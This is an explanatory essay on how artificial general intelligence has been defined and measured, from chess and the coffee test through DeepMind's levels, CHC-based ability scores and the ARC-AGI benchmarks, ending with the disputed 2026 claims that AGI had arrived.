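For decades the favoured task was chess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines very close to "ultra-intelligence". The test was behavioural, but people valued it because they assumed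 that playing well required something like human thought. Newell and colleagues considered that a machine might win by a simple trick, as different from human thinking as a wheel is from a leg, but they saw no sign of one. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take over almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. This definition mixes mechanism and behaviour, because the comparison with the brain concerns what is inside the system and the last condition concerns what it can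 do.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a 2007 book. The book's definition was also mixed, as it required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Legg and Goertzel also popularised a simpler, behavioural definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

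In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term "AGI" appealed to researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" for everyone else's work.

Three further tests were all behavioural:

- **The coffee test.** A robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee. The idea came from a prediction by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, that nobody would ever build such a robot.
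- **The robot college student test.** A robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and gets a degree.
- **The employment test.** Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed that programs should be able to do the jobs people do. He added that the ability to automate a job was enough, whether or not anyone used it, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway.

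MIRI favoured the employment test and suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job on an agreed list, although probably no single person could pass them all. It also ranked the coffee test as probably easier than getting a degree. That order is doubtful, because physical tasks that people do without thinking are often harder for machines than intellectual ones, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when machines kept struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The milestone therefore became easier partly because machines were bad at physical tasks, not because of any new discovery about intelligence.

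### DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing a single threshold for AGI with a scale. They first reviewed nine earlier definitions and found two too dependent on internal processes. Searle's "strong AI" requires a machine that literally understands, and researchers have no agreed way to check for that. Gubrud's definition compares the machine with a brain, but transformers perform well without learning as people do.

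The other seven are mostly behavioural. Morris and colleagues thought the Turing test often showed how easy people are to fool. Legg and Goertzel's definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Murray Shanahan asked for a machine that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, and Morris and colleagues welcomed his emphasis on learning. OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, may miss abilities that have no clear price. Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, such as understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but a system might pass all five without being general. Mustafa Suleyman's test, turning $100,000 into $1 million within several months, measures only profit. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models of 2023 were already AGI because they were so versatile, but Morris and colleagues replied that versatility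 is not enough if a system is unreliable.

From this review they drew six principles. A definition of AGI should:

1. concern capabilities, not processes;
2. measure both generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) and performance (how well it does them);
3. require cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks;
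4. require the potential to do the tasks, not actual deployment;
5. use realistic tasks that people value;
6. mark stages along the way, not just an endpoint.

Morris and colleagues defend the first principle mainly on practical grounds. They consider what a machine can do easier to measure than whether it thinks, and more important for judging its effects. They add in a footnote that progress in interpretability may make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures may be relevant to future definitions of AGI.

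The resulting grid has one column for narrow systems and another for general ones. It also has a level 0, below the levels shown here, for software that isn't AI, such as a calculator.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
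| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks.

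The grid also helps explain why people disagree about whether AGI exists. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at level 1, Legg's and Shanahan's at level 2 and OpenAI's at level 4. Two people could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI if they have different levels in mind.

However, the grid can't yet settle such disagreements, because Morris and colleagues didn't choose the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on 70% of tasks is Competent if "most" means more than half, but Emerging if it means at least 90%. Morris and colleagues expected the right share to be very high but below 100%, because people aren't good at everything either.

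They also wanted testers to keep adding new tasks. A system that kept passing would count as general for practical purposes, because any undiscovered failures would be too unusual to matter. That assumption is the weakest step in their case for ignoring mechanism. The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but could not work out the force on them, which is an ordinary question about an orbit.

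### Ten abilities, ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) supplied a list of tasks. They count a system as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They based the list on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which the designers of most major intelligence tests now use. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. For example, someone who does well on one vocabulary test will probably do well on another, but their score on a mental rotation test is harder to predict. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

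Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each of them ten points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around a limited set of flights | 0 | 7 |
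| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
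| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, in which GPT-4 had scored nothing.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6, which scores at least 95% on each of the reasoning tests in ARC Prize's September results. Anyone can grade the tasks by hand to produce an updated total, but two graders may not agree. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, later said that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

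### Adding up the abilities

Only a total of 100% counts as AGI, which requires full marks in every ability. The method of combining the scores therefore doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI, but it greatly affects claims about how close a system is. A system could total 95%, the figure in Khoja's forecast, while scoring only 50% in one ability.

Consider a system that scores 90% in nine abilities and 0% in the tenth, long-term memory storage. Adding up gives nine lots of 9 points, or 81%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero:

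(0.9<sup>9</sup> × 0)<sup>1/10</sup> = 0.

The minimum is also zero. Small changes to the tenth score affect the three methods very differently.

| Profile | Adding up | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in nine abilities, 0% in the tenth | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% in nine abilities, 1% in the tenth | 81% | 57% | 1% |
| 90% in nine abilities, 30% in the tenth | 84% | 81% | 30% |
| 60% in all ten | 60% | 60% | 60% |

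Adding up ability scores assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities depend on each other, so a total can make a system look general when it completely lacks something essential. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with adding up scores. They also warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

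Fourati's alternative uses the generalised mean of the scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>:

*M*<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>.

With *p* = 1, the generalised mean is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches negative infinity. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is Fourati's starting figure, one point above the published total.

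These lower figures are less rigorous than they look. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth so that they don't reduce the whole result to zero. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, when the true value is zero. Replacing zeros with one trillionth would have given about 4%. Strict formulas are also sensitive to how finely testers divide an ability, because every extra subtest is another chance to score zero. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati gets 19% with a weighted geometric mean of the subtests and 5% with an unweighted one, mainly because of a zero on one small subtest.

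No formula for combining ability scores into a total suits every purpose, because the importance of each ability depends on the work. A system that forgets everything overnight could still translate documents well, but it would struggle to manage a six-month building project. The full profile is more useful than any total because readers can check the abilities that matter for their purpose.

Burnell and colleagues' framework, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, uses only a profile. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Testers would give an AI system private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample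 of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system whose profile is above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share is higher, but such a system would still have a better all-round profile than most people.

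The framework has no scores for real systems yet. Its sample profiles are hypothetical because several faculties lack good tests. In their announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest testing gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Does the human list bring mechanism back?

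Researchers can list human abilities without making claims about mechanism. Factor analysis finds patterns in test scores, which describe how people differ, not how their brains work. Burnell and colleagues say their framework concerns what a system accomplishes, not how. They avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores because that division may be specific to humans.

Mechanism still matters when testers decide which successes to count. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to hide the lack of another. For example, a model that can't store new memories might keep the whole history of a project in its context window, the text it can process at once, and a model that can't reliably recall facts might search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues don't regard either workaround as a substitute for the missing ability. Two systems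 could therefore give the same correct answer about yesterday's meeting and deserve different marks for memory, depending on whether the answer came from stored memory or the context window.

Burnell and colleagues face the same difficulty. They say that automatic pattern matching wouldn't typically count as reasoning, and that looking up a historical date doesn't show that a system remembers it. Yet they also want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools. They acknowledge that the intelligence they attribute to a model will then depend on the software around it (its harness), which is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

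Both definitions therefore mix behaviour and mechanism in practice. The problem arises because tests designed for people rely on human limitations. Asking someone to retell yesterday's story is a good test of memory because people can't keep the full text in view overnight. A computer can keep the text available, so the tester must either forbid this or accept that the test measures something other than memory. Morris and colleagues' approach mostly avoids this problem by testing whether a system can do realistic tasks, but it reveals less about why a system fails.

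The practical reason Hendrycks and colleagues give for not counting a context window as memory is that long contexts take a lot of computation and can't cope with work that builds up over days or weeks. But a tester could check this directly by setting a task that lasts for weeks. If a system that relied on written notes did the task well and without much computation, there would be little reason left to mark it down.

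### Human tests for machines

Morris and colleagues had warned that many psychological tests may not be valid for computers. Even with valid tests, someone has to decide which abilities to include. One standard version of CHC theory has 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight, so a system that averaged 80% on the cognitive abilities and had no body would score 40%.

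Aguilera Briones makes a similar point. Psychologists developed CHC theory for other purposes, so nobody designed it to produce a particular verdict on AI. But the people who apply it to machines choose how to adapt and weight the tests and who certifies the result, and they should disclose those choices. Aguilera Briones also notes that the definition leaves open whether a system must act without being prompted. An assistant that plans an excellent trip when asked, but never notices that a trip needs planning, might get full marks.

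Speed is also awkward to score. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score, so a developer could raise a model's result by running it on faster chips. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

Some psychologists reject measuring general intelligence. Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that tests of it capture current cultural values and conditions. Alison Gopnik said that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. Gopnik's objection applies more strongly to a single score than to an ability profile, which can show such trade-offs.

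Another weakness of the total is that a machine's abilities may not correlate as people's do. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, so its total of 57% is a poor guide to how it would do on an untested ability.

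## ARC-AGI, a performance test meant to measure learning

Levels and ability profiles both score what a system can already do. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns to do something new. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on the latest version. By September one had scored 99.9%, and the organisation that runs the tests said the score did not make it AGI.

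### Two formal definitions

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for the intelligence of any agent, whether human, animal or machine:

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

- *π* is the agent. The formula represents it only by the actions it takes after each possible history of observations and rewards.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. Total reward in each one is at most 1.
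- *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates *μ*.

An agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. A specialist that excels in one environment and fails elsewhere gets a low score.

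Nobody can compute this sum, because there are infinitely many environments and no general way to compute *K*. Showing that a program is the shortest one for an environment means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those would run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. *K* also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a change of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, which could reverse the ranking of two agents.

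The measure is also purely behavioural, so a giant lookup table would score as well as a reasoner that took the same actions. It ignores how the agent acquired its abilities. Chollet objected to measuring intelligence this way in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts.

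Chollet instead defined intelligence as a system's efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, each task on which the system reaches the required skill contributes

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two people reach the same level of Spanish, one after 300 hours of study and the other after 600. If the first already spoke Italian, her faster progress doesn't show that she is the better learner. Chollet's full formula measures all three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so, like Legg and Hutter's, it cannot be computed.

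This is still a behavioural definition, because any internal process could qualify, but a tester needs to know the system's history as well as its score. Knowing both is enough to rule out Block's lookup table without examining its internal process, since every stored reply counts as prior knowledge and the result is close to zero.

Outsiders rarely know what is in a commercial model's training data, so Chollet tried to make the data irrelevant. Every ARC-AGI task follows its own rule and relies only on ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. If this works, all test-takers start from roughly the same point, and the score alone is a fair guide to learning ability.

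### Three versions of the test

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In a simple task, the first grid might contain green outlines and the second the same outlines filled with yellow. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

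The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger did little to raise scores. In 2024, the winning score in a new competition reached 53.5%, using a method that briefly trains the system on each new task's examples. That December, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, achieved a score that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called a breakthrough. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's launch paper for the third version, says no other benchmark at the time precisely identified the arrival of this kind of reasoning. Scores stayed low while models gained knowledge and rose when they began to reason, which is some evidence of construct validity.

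ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but more steps per task. For example, a key in one corner might pair each colour with a number of holes, and the test taker would have to colour every other shape according to how many holes it had. People took about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, and at least two people solved each task. The best competition entry that year scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists much higher scores for commercial models in 2026, including 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

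Some of that rise may not reflect better learning. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Its reasoning used ARC-AGI's colour code, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours. They could not tell how much this familiarity helped, or whether Google had intended it. But if developers can cover the whole format with practice puzzles, they can train a model to do well on the test without making it better at learning.

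ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can use a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In the game cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 discovered both effects within six moves but never combined them into a plan and scored zero, while GPT-5.5 mistook the game for one about sand.

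The scores depend on how many actions a system takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it earns about (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup> for that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so completing only the first three levels of a five-level game earns at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A low score can therefore mean that a system got stuck or that it finished but took many more actions than the baseline.

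Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed. Humans can solve 100% of the games, as ARC Prize states, but a typical person cannot solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

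### GPT-6 Astra's two results

The best score at launch was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. On 2 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results under two harnesses.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can keep notes between moves, but its private reasoning is discarded after each one. The provider adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models, which keep the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort.

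| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
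| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. It scores far higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than it does at maximum effort without the adapter. One explanation is that a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again at every move, so it benefits more from thinking hard each time. That doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize scores only one run per setting, so small differences, such as between 98.6% and 99.9%, may be due to chance.

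In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though it had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra wrote its notes on objects, controls and plans in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented as it played. Under the standard harness, these notes were one of the few things Astra could carry forward, so they probably affected its play.

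### The model or the whole system

A behavioural definition has to specify whose behaviour counts, and Astra's two columns of results differ on this, although the neural network is the same in both. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which uses ARC-AGI-3 in its experiments, treats what the agent sees and which actions it may take as part of the test's specification, so changing them produces a different test even if the underlying game stays the same. If memory is treated the same way, Astra took two tests and did much better on one of them.

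When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard because it had seen the effect of a specialised one. Researchers at Duke University had built that harness after studying three of the public games, and the foundation tested it on others. In a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained its designers' insight into certain kinds of game, which did not help with the rest.

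Later harnesses performed well across the whole public set. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 99% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. When a game went badly, they replayed it with the stronger model and kept the better score. The engineering is impressive, but the score is poor evidence of how a model copes with an unfamiliar game, because anyone can study the public games in advance.

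OpenAI published a different kind of complaint later that month. It had found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old material. Neither setting contains information about the games, but the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

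Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his reply that harnesses must not be built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but that general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, which he considered acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results under both harnesses.

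Chollet's distinction follows from his definition. A harness with strategies for these games gives the system extra prior knowledge, which would count against it under that definition. The adapter keeps the model's reasoning between moves, which adds no knowledge about the games and only lets the model use what it has learned while playing. The human testers also remembered their thoughts between moves, so using the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer. A person who forgot everything after each move except what they had written in a note would probably play badly too.

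The standard harness is still useful for comparing models with each other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. The comparable figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an eightfold improvement in two months. TNW also objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. This objection is less convincing, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can turn on.

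ARC Prize also argues for keeping the standard harness because a future AGI should be able to solve the games without help from its provider. On that view, the 62.7% score shows a real weakness in deciding what to write down. Whether that weakness matters depends on the purpose. The adapter score is more useful to a company choosing software for a long project, since it will use the software with memory switched on, while the standard score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how well a model can organise its own notes.

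By December 2026 the gap between scores with and without an adapter had narrowed only a little. ARC Prize lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra used an adapter for its perfect score and scored 70.3% under the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness with 81.2%, so the choice of harness also changes which model comes first. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its adapter and 49.8% without.

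### Why a perfect score did not settle the matter

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI had arrived, and it repeated this in September while OpenAI was announcing an AGI era. Mike Knoop, who founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

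Their main reason is that the test is narrow. Each game has fixed rules, a definite end and no randomness, and the board changes only when the player moves. Most people who finish a game do so within minutes. Someone learning to run a restaurant has to deal with staff who leave, suppliers who change their prices and a goal that is partly a matter of judgement. They may also wait months to find out whether a decision was right. Astra's result shows that it can learn one kind of thing very efficiently, but the definition covers every skill people can learn.

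ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't fully match Chollet's definition of intelligence, because it counts the actions a system takes in a game but not the experience that went into training it. The designers try to make that experience irrelevant by keeping the private games unlike the public ones. But a game that seems new to its designers can still resemble thousands that a developer has generated for training. If Astra's efficiency depends on a vast amount of such training, its score overstates its intelligence as Chollet defined it. Nothing ARC Prize has published shows that this happened, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing what was in the training data.

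Counting actions also leaves out computation. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers between $13 and $18. Astra used moves more efficiently than people did but cost much more. ARC Prize counted actions because they allow a direct comparison between people and machines, a choice it called "opinionated". This was reasonable for studying learning, but an employer deciding whether to automate a job would care more about the cost.

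ARC Prize takes a low score on its tests as evidence of a gap between people and machines, and a high score as evidence only that that particular test no longer detects it. The Turing test was supposed to work the opposite way, with a pass being good evidence of thought and a failure showing little. OpenAI's experiment weakens the case for reading low scores this way, because part of the gap that ARC-AGI-3 measured in the spring came from the harness. Some of the gap remained, however, as GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person with the changed harness.

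### Moved goalposts or a shrinking gap

ARC Prize is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. To a sceptic, it can look as if the designers change the standard each time machines pass the test, by announcing that the real test is the next one. The publicity for ARC-AGI-3 supports this complaint. The foundation presented ARC-AGI-3 as a warning of AGI's arrival in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, so a reader could fairly have expected a score of 99.9% to be that warning.

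Alternatively, the tests can be read as a series that, as a whole, tracks the remaining gap between people and AI. On this view, beating one version was never meant to be enough. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, describes each version as a response to limitations revealed by progress on the previous one. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) used the same idea as its definition of AGI when it launched ARC-AGI-2.

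The record mostly supports the second reading. Moving the goalposts means changing the standard after seeing the result, and ARC Prize had published this standard almost two years before Astra. It had also announced ARC-AGI-2 by the time it reported o3's success on ARC-AGI-1. The new versions have also been informative, because scores on each began near zero and rose only when models gained an ability they had lacked.

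But it's unclear how the rule could confirm that AGI has arrived. Designers may fail to find a task that is easy for people and hard for machines because none exists or because they didn't look hard enough. ARC Prize hasn't said who must search or for how long. It could fix this by stating in advance that AGI has arrived if, say, ten independent teams spend a year trying to design such a task and all fail. The rule also doesn't exclude physical tasks, although every version of ARC-AGI has run on a screen. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is easy for most adults, so on a strict reading, AGI wouldn't arrive until robots could do it.

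ARC-AGI-4 will be a useful test of the two readings. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. In January 2026, months before Astra, Chollet and colleagues had already named this kind of innovation as something machines lacked, so the target is not a reaction to Astra's score. If untrained people find the tasks easy, ARC-AGI-4 will continue the series on its original terms. If the tasks require inventions that most people could never make, ARC Prize will have replaced the ordinary human standard with a higher one, and the complaint about goalposts will be justified.

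## The claims of 2026 that AGI had arrived

In 2026 several people declared that AGI had arrived, although researchers still had no agreed definition of it. Four academics argued in February that existing language models already qualified. In September the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia made similar claims about one new model, GPT-6 Astra. The academics defended a standard that their critics could dispute, but the executives offered none, so anyone checking their claim had to choose a test first.

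### The argument from performance

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each.

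Much of their case rejects conditions that they think people impose only on machines. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for UC San Diego, they hold that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike design or superhuman ability. They also argue that a machine doesn't need to move, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. It doesn't need to act on its own either, because an Oracle of Delphi that only gave accurate answers when asked would still be intelligent. They don't count slow learning against a model, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength plays as well as one who took a year. Chollet's definition implies the opposite, since it measures intelligence by how little experience a learner needs.

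They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level, which means basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- expert level, which means gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
- superhuman level, which means revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that frontier models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because few humans reach it either.

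They rely on performance for a reason close to Turing's. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their remark that with other humans, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". They accept that no single test is decisive and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think evidence accumulates.

Each exemption is reasonable taken separately, but Hawking set his own goals and never stopped learning. His case shows that an intelligent being can lack movement, not that a system could lack movement, initiative and efficient learning all at once and still have general intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues are also inconsistent, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do but dismiss the demand for physical skills as bias towards humans. They could avoid this by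 saying which human tasks count as cognitive, but whether a system qualified as AGI would then depend on that list.

### The replies

Some critics objected to inferring AGI from performance alone. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers built language models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

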